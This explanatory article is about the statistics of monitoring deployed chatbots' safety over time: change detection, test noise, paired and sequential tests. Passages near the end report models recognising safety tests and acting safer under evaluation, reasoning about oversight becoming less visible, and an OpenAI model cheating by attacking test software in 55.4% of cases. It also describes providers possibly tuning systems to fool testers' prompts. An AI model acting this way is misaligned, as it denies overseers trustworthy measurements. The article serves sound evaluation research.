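The first two intervals overlap a great deal, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra test. But it is more than 2,000 times cheaper and can detect smaller changes. It reliably detected a change when the researchers removed about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra test did so only when they removed one in 16, and the text comparison only when they removed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

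The team then checked 189 live endpoints (each a model as served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They had no record of real changes to compare with, so they set a strict rule for raising an alarm. Among other conditions, *S* had to exceed 1.0, meaning that probabilities had typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. The method can detect much smaller changes in the laboratory, but those would not have raised an alarm under this rule.

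Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can compress these models or alter the software that runs them, even though the published weights stay the same. Open-weight models also dominated the count partly because most of the monitoring covered their hosts. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure accounted for 11.3 of the 42.8 years of combined observation and three of the changes, or about one change per endpoint every four years, compared with roughly one a year for the other providers. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

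OpenAI's endpoints triggered no alarms. One of them was a dated version of GPT-4o for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 serving labels. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that a set-up can vary constantly without changing the output much.

The overall rate, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, is equivalent to about a 7% chance of a change each month. With that rate and the other assumptions of the earlier example, about 55% of monthly alarms would be true, instead of 25%. This partly answers the objection that alarms between updates are mostly false. The proportion would be lower for changes that affect safety, which the study did not count.

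### Detection from output alone

Log-probability tracking works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, did so. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which two candidate tokens almost exactly tie.

When two tokens are tied as a model's most likely next token, rounding noise makes both appear across repeated requests, even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, so one of them stops appearing, but the same change would not displace a token that was clearly the most likely. To find prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, the tester sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each border input 50 times as a baseline,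 and later sends five of them three times each to check whether the mix of answers has changed.

Three samples of one prompt are weak evidence that a model has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time even when the model is the same. The probability of this happening for all five prompts at once is only about one in a thousand.

On altered copies of nine open-weight models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only output text reached 0.88 at $67 a year. In a live trial of 53 endpoints over 23 days, daily checks found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This confirmation matters because the log-probability study had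 none for the 37 changes it found.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the tester accumulates evidence from a stream of ordinary prompts and may check it at any time.

### Harmless changes and invisible ones

A change detector can show that a model's output has changed, but not whether the model has become less safe. New graphics chips, a compressed model or a rewritten instruction may all trigger an alarm, and the alarm doesn't identify the cause. At one provider, the tracked tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. More sensitive detectors raise more alarms over changes that don't affect safety. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which will rarely make a chatbot easier to misuse, but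 someone still has to spend time on the alarm.

Log-probability tracking can also miss a change, which is the more serious error. The letter "x" passes a biology filter whether the filter is strict, lax or off, and the model's probabilities are the same in each case. If only the filters had changed, log-probability tracking would therefore probably have missed the new blocks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the shifts in Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. These probes are best at detecting changes to weights, instructions and serving software, while the largest changes in BioTIER scores seem to have come from filters.

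A test of filters would need prompts close to the line between what they block and what they allow. BioTIER's benign tier includes many of these, and detecting a block doesn't require a grader, so running a small set could take fairly few resources. But the test would cover only the topics in that set.

Full evaluations can also miss changes in a model's behaviour. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five test periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. BioTIER records whether a model gave a substantive answer but not how useful the answer would be to an attacker, and it does not try jailbreaks. A model could therefore keep the same refusal score for months while giving more helpful answers to the prompts it does not refuse.

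### Prompts that wear out

Every rerun sends the same questions to the company whose model is being tested. If the company stores them and later trains on them, or tunes its filters against them, the score can rise without any improvement on new requests. Frequent testing gives the company more chances to collect the questions. This leakage biases the score, and more repeats would not remove the bias. Leakage cannot explain the falls in GPT-5.5's and Grok's refusal scores, but it could in principle contribute to a rise like Gemini's.

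Marshall and colleagues limit access to BioTIER and reserve a set of prompts to check for leakage. If the score on the regular prompts rises while the score on the reserved ones does not, the regular prompts have probably leaked. The reserved set stays useful only if testers rarely send it to models.

A provider could also evade the tests deliberately. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that recognises a tester's prompts and tunes a changed system to answer them as before. An hourly request for one token in reply to "x" would be easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues respond that treating such requests differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

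Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders private ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. Rotating prompts also gives a larger margin of error than reusing them. As a compromise, testers can replace a few prompts at a time and run the old and new ones side by side on the day of the switch to measure any difference in difficulty.

### A cheap probe that triggers a full evaluation

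Supporters of continuous testing can accept most of these criticisms and split the work into two stages. A lightweight probe runs every hour to detect changes in the model, but does not measure safety. When it detects one, the tester runs the full evaluation to find out whether the change affects safety. The log-probability study recommends this arrangement, with its own method as the first stage.

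Rough prices show where this saves money. If each of the company's 500 requests uses 100 tokens and each response 300, one run would cost about $2 before grading, at the prices in the log-probability study. Hourly runs would cost about $17,000 a year, compared with 14 cents for the probe. But daily runs would cost only about $700 a year, which a company with one chatbot could easily afford. The savings matter more to an outside group that watches hundreds of endpoints. DailyBench, a volunteer-scale project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The savings matter most when the second stage needs human experts, because having them repeat their work every day would be too expensive.

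In two-stage testing, the full evaluation can only examine changes that the probe detects. If the probe detects 90% of a certain kind of change and the full evaluation confirms 80% of those, the two together catch 72%. They catch none of the filter changes that the probe cannot detect. Two-stage testing therefore still needs a full evaluation at set intervals, whether or not the probe has raised an alarm.

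Disclosure could partly make up for what testing misses. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large shift in dangerous abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and drift in a broad set of outputs would require the developer to update its documentation. Any change to a component such as a filter, an instruction or a routing rule would require a logged notice within a fixed period. These notices would reveal the changes that a cheap probe misses, but they depend on the developer's cooperation. Outsiders may also need permission to test at all, since six of the nine developers in the study had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

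If an hourly probe had raised an alarm, the company with the chatbot would only have rerun its 500 prompts, and one more run would not have settled the matter.

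## The case for repeating each test more before testing more often

Some evaluators would advise the company to measure how much the score moves when nothing has changed before adding more test dates. Suppose single runs of an unchanged chatbot have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as in the earlier example with between-run noise. Over a year, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 6 points apart with monthly runs and about 8 with weekly runs. Anyone who plotted those scores might think the unchanged chatbot had got worse for a few months and then recovered.

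Testing on more dates gives the company more chance patterns to misread. Repeating each test shows how large these patterns can be, and the company can use this in every later comparison as long as it keeps the same test. Two-stage testing also needs repeats, because the full evaluation that follows an alarm is just as noisy.

Researchers in other parts of machine learning raised similar concerns earlier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites Henderson and colleagues, who reported trouble reproducing baseline results in 2018, and Agarwal and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that expensive benchmarks had led researchers to rely on very few runs. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues proposed ways to measure the variance of language-model benchmarks, and Miller published the error-bar methods described earlier. How much run-to-run variation matters for safety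 tests depends on its size and source.

### Repeated responses and reworded prompts

Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, so every model answered every prompt 20 times. A grading model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

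This range makes ordinary test scores look less reliable than they are. It combines four temperatures, whereas most tests use one. With the temperature fixed at 0, labels changed across the five seeds on 5% to 12% of prompts, and at a temperature of 1 they changed on 13% to 24%. Many changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across the models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Collecting more responses also increases the share of prompts whose label changes at least once, even though the model is no less stable. For example, if a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, 20 responses have a 64% chance of including at least one compliance.

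Knowing how often one response matches the usual verdict is more useful for planning a test. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority verdict of five responses on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three responses raised the temperature 1 figure to 94.8%. All three figures are slightly too high because the responses being checked also count towards the majority of five.

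Many verdicts can change while the overall refusal rate barely moves. Suppose the company runs its test twice in one day, and in the second run 60 prompts switch from refusal to compliance while 56 switch the other way. Almost a quarter of the 500 verdicts have changed, but there are only four fewer refusals, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. These changes matter less to a company that tracks the overall rate than to someone worried about a persistent attacker. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one full compliance, about 13% of the total. For half of these, an attacker could expect to succeed within about two attempts.

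Wording has a similar effect. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests to five models at temperature zero. Each request came in five versions: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The average rate of unsafe answers stayed between 8% and 13% across the versions. But 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, and to 27.8% in at least one version.

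Repeating the original wording would not have found these failures. Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times each to two of the models, and no request that had been safe became unsafe. On average, a single version found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five versions, and three versions found 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of versions, three of which used the same Chinese translation tool. The indirect questions kept the harmful intent only 82% of the time, so some of the safe answers to them were answers to a milder question.

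An evaluator who can collect extra responses should therefore often use them to test new wordings instead of exact repeats. This improves the estimate of how a chatbot handles harmful requests in general. It helps less with detecting drift, because the error from using the same wordings every month mostly cancels when months are compared.

With the tested model at temperature zero, Larsen found changed labels on 5% to 12% of prompts, while Zhou and colleagues found none. The two studies used different models. Larsen also used three labels and left the grader at its default temperature of 1, while Zhou and colleagues set their grader's temperature to zero. The noise seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so evaluators can't safely use a figure from someone else's study.

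### Servers and agents

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often server batching changes whether a model refuses. Kadadekar compared results for each prompt under different batch conditions, at temperature zero, on three small open-weight models. The labels from automated scoring changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which made it look as though batching affected safety more than ability.

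Most of this did not hold up. Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowered the overall rate to about 0.16%. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as an answer. In a larger test of 15 models, safety showed no general tendency to change more than ability, and more of the changes were towards refusal (159) than compliance (81). Kadadekar then reran 55 flagged cases, and 22 changed labels on ordinary server software while none did on software that removes the effect of batch size.

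At a rate of 0.16%, batching would change about one verdict in the company's 500-prompt test. One person did the manual review, and the models were much smaller than those behind most chatbots. Still, the result suggests that batching adds little noise to tests in which the model gives one short answer.

Many capability evaluations test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a file search. These tests are different because a small change in an early step can affect everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested each model with two scaffolds and two temperatures and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

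Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in scores for any combination of model and scaffold. The standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, the same as or larger than at the recommended temperature. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens. The first then searched a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Temperature zero also lowered some scores. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero to get a reproducible result would have understated this model's ability by 11 points.

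One run also can't show whether an agent reliably solves a third of the problems or solves each of them a third of the time. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. In a test of hacking ability, the 52.9% would be closer to what an attacker willing to keep trying could achieve.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on a set of 500 coding problems with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to have 80% power to detect a difference of 2 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes two. A hacking test with 50 similar tasks would have about three times the standard deviation if the noise comes mainly from individual attempts, so confirming small gains in dangerous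 abilities could take many more runs.

### Better grading

In Kadadekar's study, better grading would have removed most of the apparent instability, while collecting more responses would have produced more false changes to check. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) reports a related fault in an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its grading model without setting a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, up to about half of the verdicts on some borderline responses disagreed.

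Setting the grader's temperature to zero helped but did not fully solve the problem. Across 690 calls to graders from two providers, one or two of seven items still changed verdict even under the strictest settings. Tamba chose these items because they were borderline, so the proportion would be much lower in an ordinary test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Users can no longer set the temperature on some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

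An evaluator can measure this noise by grading the same saved text more than once. Larsen did this by accident, because some models gave exactly the same response under several seeds. The grader gave conflicting grades to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Its reliability therefore depended on which model it was grading, so checking it on one model's responses may not show how reliable it is on another's.

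Repeating a test cannot settle what should count as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each on several models. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS 20B. The ratio rose to 11 when failures to refuse also counted, then fell to 2.5 when gibberish was added, because GPT-OSS 20B produced a lot of it. Doubling the number of repetitions would hardly have changed these ratios.

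Manual checks can take fairly little work when the company compares two runs. If the verdict changed on 40 of 500 prompts, a reviewer can read the 80 responses to those prompts instead of all 1,000. The reviewer will miss errors that the grader made in the same way both times, but those don't affect the comparison.

### Training the same model more than once

Repeating a test on one model can't show how much the result depends on chance in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless question-and-answer data, training five copies of each with different seeds. They tested every copy on the 440 harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of the prompts and another with 82%.

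Sampling alone would spread five such scores by less than 5 points on average, so the training seed probably caused much of the gap. But this was the widest gap among many comparisons. In every case, fine-tuning made the model more harmful than the original. Someone who trained only one copy would have gotten the direction of the change right but could have been well off on its size.

A developer should therefore train several copies of a model to judge a training method, but it needs only one copy to decide whether that copy is fit to release.

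### Comparing the same prompts in pairs

Reusing the same prompts removes the variation between prompts from a comparison, as the variance formula shows. It also lets the company see how results changed on individual prompts. The table gives two hypothetical ways the refusal rate could have fallen from 80% to 76%.

| Result for the same 500 prompts | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in both months | 370 | 330 |
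| Refused only in April | 30 | 70 |
| Refused only in May | 10 | 50 |
| Refused in neither month | 90 | 50 |
| Fall in the refusal rate, with 95% margin | 4.0 ± 2.5 points | 4.0 ± 4.3 points |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.2% | 8% |

Prompts with the same result in both months don't show the direction of a change, so the comparison uses only the others. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. If the chatbot is the same, a prompt whose result changes is equally likely to move in either direction. It would be surprising if 30 of 40 changed prompts moved in one direction, but much less so if 70 of 120 did. Both cases have a net change of 20 prompts, so a company that saved only its two averages could not tell them apart.

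Pairing each request with its translation strengthens the evidence in Zhou and colleagues' data. When they translated the requests into Chinese, 24 of GPT-4o-mini's answers changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe, raising the rate of unsafe answers from 7.6% to 13.5%. If the two sets of answers had come from unrelated requests, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, which is weak evidence in a study that made 20 such comparisons. With pairing, the probability is about one in 100,000.

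Even a paired test has little power when few requests change between runs. In the 20 comparisons, the median number of requests that changed was 26. With 26 changes, the test had 80% power only if at least about 78% of them went in one direction. Six comparisons were significant after correcting for multiple testing, but the test could have missed real effects in several of the others.

McNemar's test also assumes that results for different prompts change independently. If server conditions make the chatbot slightly more compliant one day, results for many prompts shift in the same direction and the test detects a change, even though the effect may be gone by the next morning. To rule this out, the company has to know how much results vary between whole runs.

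### Testing a system against itself

The most direct way to measure the noise between runs is to run the full test several times on an unchanged system and see how much the scores differ. Suppose the company runs the test once a day on five days in one week, and the chatbot refuses 400, 411, 392, 407 and 390 of the 500 prompts. The average refusal rate is 80%, and the standard deviation of the five scores is 1.8 percentage points.

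The company can then work out how much of this variation comes from individual responses. If sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the remaining between-run noise has a standard deviation of about √(1.8² − 1.0²) ≈ 1.5 points. A single run in May would have to differ from the average of these five runs by about 5.6 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If the company also ran the test on five days in May, a difference of about 2.7 points between the two averages would be significant, so a fall to 76% would be too.

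Five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The true standard deviation in this example could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.3 points. Twenty runs would narrow the range to about 1.4 to 2.7. The company can build up to twenty gradually by adding results from each later week in which it has good reason to think nothing changed.

The company can use the same runs to test its alarm rule, which should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the rule raises an alarm for 20% of pairs of runs from the unchanged chatbot, it doesn't account for some source of noise. This check works even if nobody knows what the source is.

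It is hard to know whether the system has stayed the same between runs. Drift is unlikely between runs an hour apart, but they share most of the server conditions that cause between-run noise. Runs weeks apart capture more of that noise, but the supplier may have updated something in between. A developer can check its own records for changes. A customer could run a lightweight log-probability probe alongside the test, though it would usually miss a changed filter.

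### What a test with no failures can show

Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. If each response fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the company's chatbot had refused all 500 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 responses without a failure.

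The rule helps interpret studies that report zero events. Zhou and colleagues found no newly unsafe requests among 370 when they repeated the original wording, so the true rate could be up to about 0.8%. They give 1.0% because they used a two-sided interval. Kadadekar found no changes in 55 cases, which is compatible with a rate of about 5%. This shows a large improvement over 22 changes in 55, but not that the new software removes the problem entirely.

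Repeated sampling finds failures that a few responses would miss. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance of failing at least once in three responses and a 63% chance in 100. In Broadwater's study, all four models had fewer prompts with no failures after deeper sampling than after three responses per prompt. More attempts should find more failures, so this doesn't mean that the average failure rate had been wrong. Broadwater also found that estimates of the failure rate improved little after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. That range is reasonable for failures that happen several times in a hundred, but if a prompt fails once in 1,000 responses, 50 responses will show no failure 95% of the time.

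A request's wording also affects whether repeated tests find a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when the researchers used the most harmful rewording of each. Trying several rewordings also gives the model more chances to fail, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, 100 harmless responses to one wording of a request are poor evidence that the model will respond safely to other wordings.

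The responses also have to be independent, and Broadwater warns that shared server conditions can make them less so. This is a particular problem at temperature zero, where 100 identical responses may provide little more evidence than one.

Even with a very large *n*, the results cover only the situations in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI added that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use, since the test covered only two planted targets. The 3/*n* rule could bound how often Astra attacks those targets, but not how it behaves elsewhere.

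### What replicates on one day miss

Repeating a test many times measures a model's behaviour precisely, but only for the day of the test. Collecting a hundred responses to each BioTIER prompt in May, instead of ten, would not have predicted the 28-point rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate by July.

Repeating a test on the same day also doesn't reduce between-run noise, so some of any extra testing has to be done in separate runs on separate days. Replication therefore seems more like frequent testing than its supporters sometimes suggest. How to divide a fixed number of responses between runs is a separate calculation.

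Repeat runs are most useful when the change that matters is small. A single run of 500 prompts is enough to detect a jump like Gemini's, and a second date would have been far more useful than a second run in May. For a fall of 2 or 3 points, extra dates without repeat runs would mostly add noise. Repeating tests makes most sense for detecting gradual declines and small gains in an agent's abilities. It is a poor way to catch a filter that fails overnight, and a company that spent a month measuring its noise before starting to monitor would be unprotected during that month.

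### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 3 December 2026) reported OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Its responses in a test may then look safer than the ones ordinary users get. The Astra system card lists this among the limits on its alignment results.

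If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the score is biased, and repeating the test can't average that bias out. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't, and it recognises 90% of the test prompts. Its expected score is 93.5%, although real users would see a refusal rate of 80%. Using 50,000 separate prompts instead of 500 would cut the standard error from 1.1 points to 0.1, which would make the score look very reliable even though it would still be about 13.5 points too high.

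Comparisons over time are reliable only if the model recognises the same share of test prompts each time. If an older version of this chatbot had recognised half of the test prompts, it would have scored 87.5%. The new version would appear 6 points safer even though it treated real users the same way, and repeating both tests would show the same difference.

There is good evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour, but the size of the effect is less certain. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they inserted reasoning about being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), another study found that the size and direction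 of the effect varied between models, and a third found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

A model recognising a test does not always invalidate it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a high-stakes task may make a model suspect a test both during evaluation and in real use. If the model is equally suspicious in both settings, the test still represents real use fairly well. The bias comes from clues that exist only in the test, such as unrealistic data or tools that respond in odd ways.

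Evaluators can't fully measure the problem by searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of tests. OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may stop being visible there as training continues. It also found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

More realistic tests can help. Digital Today reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests 99.72% of the time, and that a new method that recreates real conditions of use sharply lowered this rate. When OpenAI compared the method's predictions with what happened after release, the predicted rate was off by a factor of ten or more for only one type of misbehaviour. A factor of ten is a loose standard for a company trying to detect a four-point change, but the company could still base its test requests on real conversations, which would be harder for a model to recognise than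 a list of 500 isolated harmful requests.

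## Whether repeated testing can keep false alarms under control

Critics of frequent testing say that anyone who tests an unchanged chatbot often enough will eventually find a "change". With ordinary tests, they are right. If each of *k* independent tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which gives the earlier figures of 46% a year for monthly tests and 93% for weekly ones. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes this as a trap for anyone who monitors a live model, since an ordinary test repeated on an endless stream of data will raise a false alarm sooner or later. Supporters of frequent testing reply that statisticians found a way out in the 1940s. They developed sequential tests, which an evaluator may check repeatedly as data arrive while the false-alarm rate stays under a set limit.

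### What goes wrong with ordinary tests

The simplest fix is to make each test stricter. A company that tests every week can divide its 5% allowance by 52, giving each test a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. With 500 fresh prompts per test, the margin for a comparison then rises from 5 points to 8.4. In any given week, the company would have only about a 5% chance of noticing a fall in refusals from 80% to 76%. This method wastes data, because each week's test ignores the evidence from earlier weeks.

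Pooling the data and testing the growing total after each new batch doesn't solve the problem either. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies in which there was nothing to find and applied an ordinary 5% test 100 times as the data accumulated. At least one test gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. With independent tests the share would have been 99%, but it was lower here because successive tests shared most of their data. Using a sequential test instead reduced it from 37.6% to 2.2%.

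*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies a method that Li describes as the industry default to an automated grader's scores. After every new score, the method compares a recent window of scores with a baseline. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged score streams in one dataset and 67% in another, while Li's sequential test did so on 3% in each.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two specific failure rates. Suppose the company has a set of especially dangerous requests, and its chatbot normally gives a harmful answer to 2% of them. The company wants to know whether the rate has risen to 4%. It accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants 80% power. The test works as follows:

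1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each response, multiply the score by the probability of that result at a 4% failure rate, divided by its probability at 2%. A harmful answer multiplies the score by 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, and a safe one by 0.96 / 0.98 ≈ 0.98.
3. If the score reaches 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, stop and raise an alarm.
4. If the score falls to 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21, stop and conclude that the rate has not risen.
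5. Otherwise, collect another response.

One harmful answer outweighs about 34 safe ones. The test would end with an alarm after four harmful answers in a row, or with an all-clear after 76 safe answers in a row.

Wald's approximation for the average length of the test uses the logarithm of the score, because multiplying scores is the same as adding logarithms:

average length ≈ average log score at the end / average change in log score per response

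The test needs about 210 responses on average if the true rate is 2%, and about 240 if it is 4%. A test with a fixed number of responses would need about 390 for the same error rates. The figure of 210 is the average final log score divided by the average change per response. At a true rate of 2%, the log score ends at ln 16 ≈ 2.77 about 5% of the time and at ln 0.21 ≈ −1.56 the rest, which averages −1.34, and it falls by about 0.0063 per response. The same calculation gives the figure for 4%.

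The true averages are slightly higher, because the score usually jumps past 16 instead of landing on it. The test also takes longer when the true rate is between the two being compared. It averages about 300 responses at 2.9%, and a single test can by chance run past 390. Still, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer responses on average at either of the two rates being compared.

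Saving trials is valuable when each one is a long task for an agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) considers testing whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. It reports that a fixed test needs about 109 trials, while Wald's test needs an average of 52 if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, since Wald's approximation gives about 54 in both cases, but 54 is still about half the number a fixed test needs.

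Wald's test doesn't fully answer the critics, because it controls false alarms only within a single test. If a company starts a new test every month, its chance of having had at least one false alarm still grows with each test.

### Betting that something has changed

A more flexible family of tests treats the evidence as winnings in a game. The company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 2%. Before each response it chooses a stake, λ. Its money is then multiplied by

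1 + λ (*X* − 0.02)

where *X* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If the rate really is 2%, *X* − 0.02 averages zero, so the bet is fair and no choice of stake makes money on average. The stake can depend on every earlier response but not on the one about to arrive, and it has to be small enough that the money can never fall below zero. A stake of about 1.02 gives exactly the multipliers in Wald's test, 2 and 0.98.

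An e-value is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, so a large e-value is evidence of a change. It can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that is fair if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how often this evidence misleads. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $*c* is at most 1/*c*. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 5%, for example, a gambler who stopped at $20 would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

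So the company can check its winnings after every response for as long as it likes. If it raises an alarm only when they reach $20, the chance that it ever raises a false one is at most 5%. This contradicts the critics' claim that, with enough checks, a company will always find a change.

The guarantee makes detection slower. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that, for bets like this one, the average wait for an alarm after a real change is roughly the logarithm of the alarm limit divided by the average growth in log winnings. At a failure rate of 4%, this is about 380 responses, compared with 240 for Wald's test. But the company will almost certainly catch the rise if it keeps testing, whereas Wald's test would miss it one time in five.

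A badly chosen stake can make a change much slower to detect. If the rate had risen only to 3%, detecting the rise would take about 3,800 responses on average with a stake of 1.02, and about 1,350 with the best stake. Evaluators rarely know the size of a change in advance, so they usually adjust the stake based on the responses so far.

The same game can produce an interval for the failure rate. The evaluator plays against every possible rate at once and discards a rate once the winnings against it reach $20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate with 95% probability only at a sample size chosen beforehand. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that this guarantee may fail when the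 evaluator stops because the interval looks narrow enough.

A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. With a standard method, its margin of error is about 1.5 times as large, even at the sample size the evaluator tuned it for. For the company's 500 prompts and 80% refusal rate, the margin would be about 5.4 percentage points instead of 3.5.

### Finding out when the rate changed

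These tests work well for showing whether a failure rate is above a limit, but a company monitoring a live chatbot usually wants to know whether the rate has changed recently, and when. The betting test is slow to detect a change because it loses money while the failure rate is acceptable. After 1,000 responses at a 2% failure rate, the company's $1 would typically have shrunk to less than a cent. If the rate then rose to 4%, reaching $20 would take about 1,180 more responses, three times as many as if the company had restarted the test with $1.

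CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. After each response, the evaluator calculates

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *ℓₜ*)

where *ℓₜ* is the logarithm of the multiplier in Wald's test, about +0.69 for a harmful answer and −0.02 for a safe one. The evaluator raises an alarm when *S* reaches a limit, *h*. As *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains, resetting the sum to zero means that evidence of a change doesn't first have to make up for a long healthy period. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that this method has the shortest worst-case delay for a given average time to a false alarm, if the evaluator knows how the data behave before and after the change.

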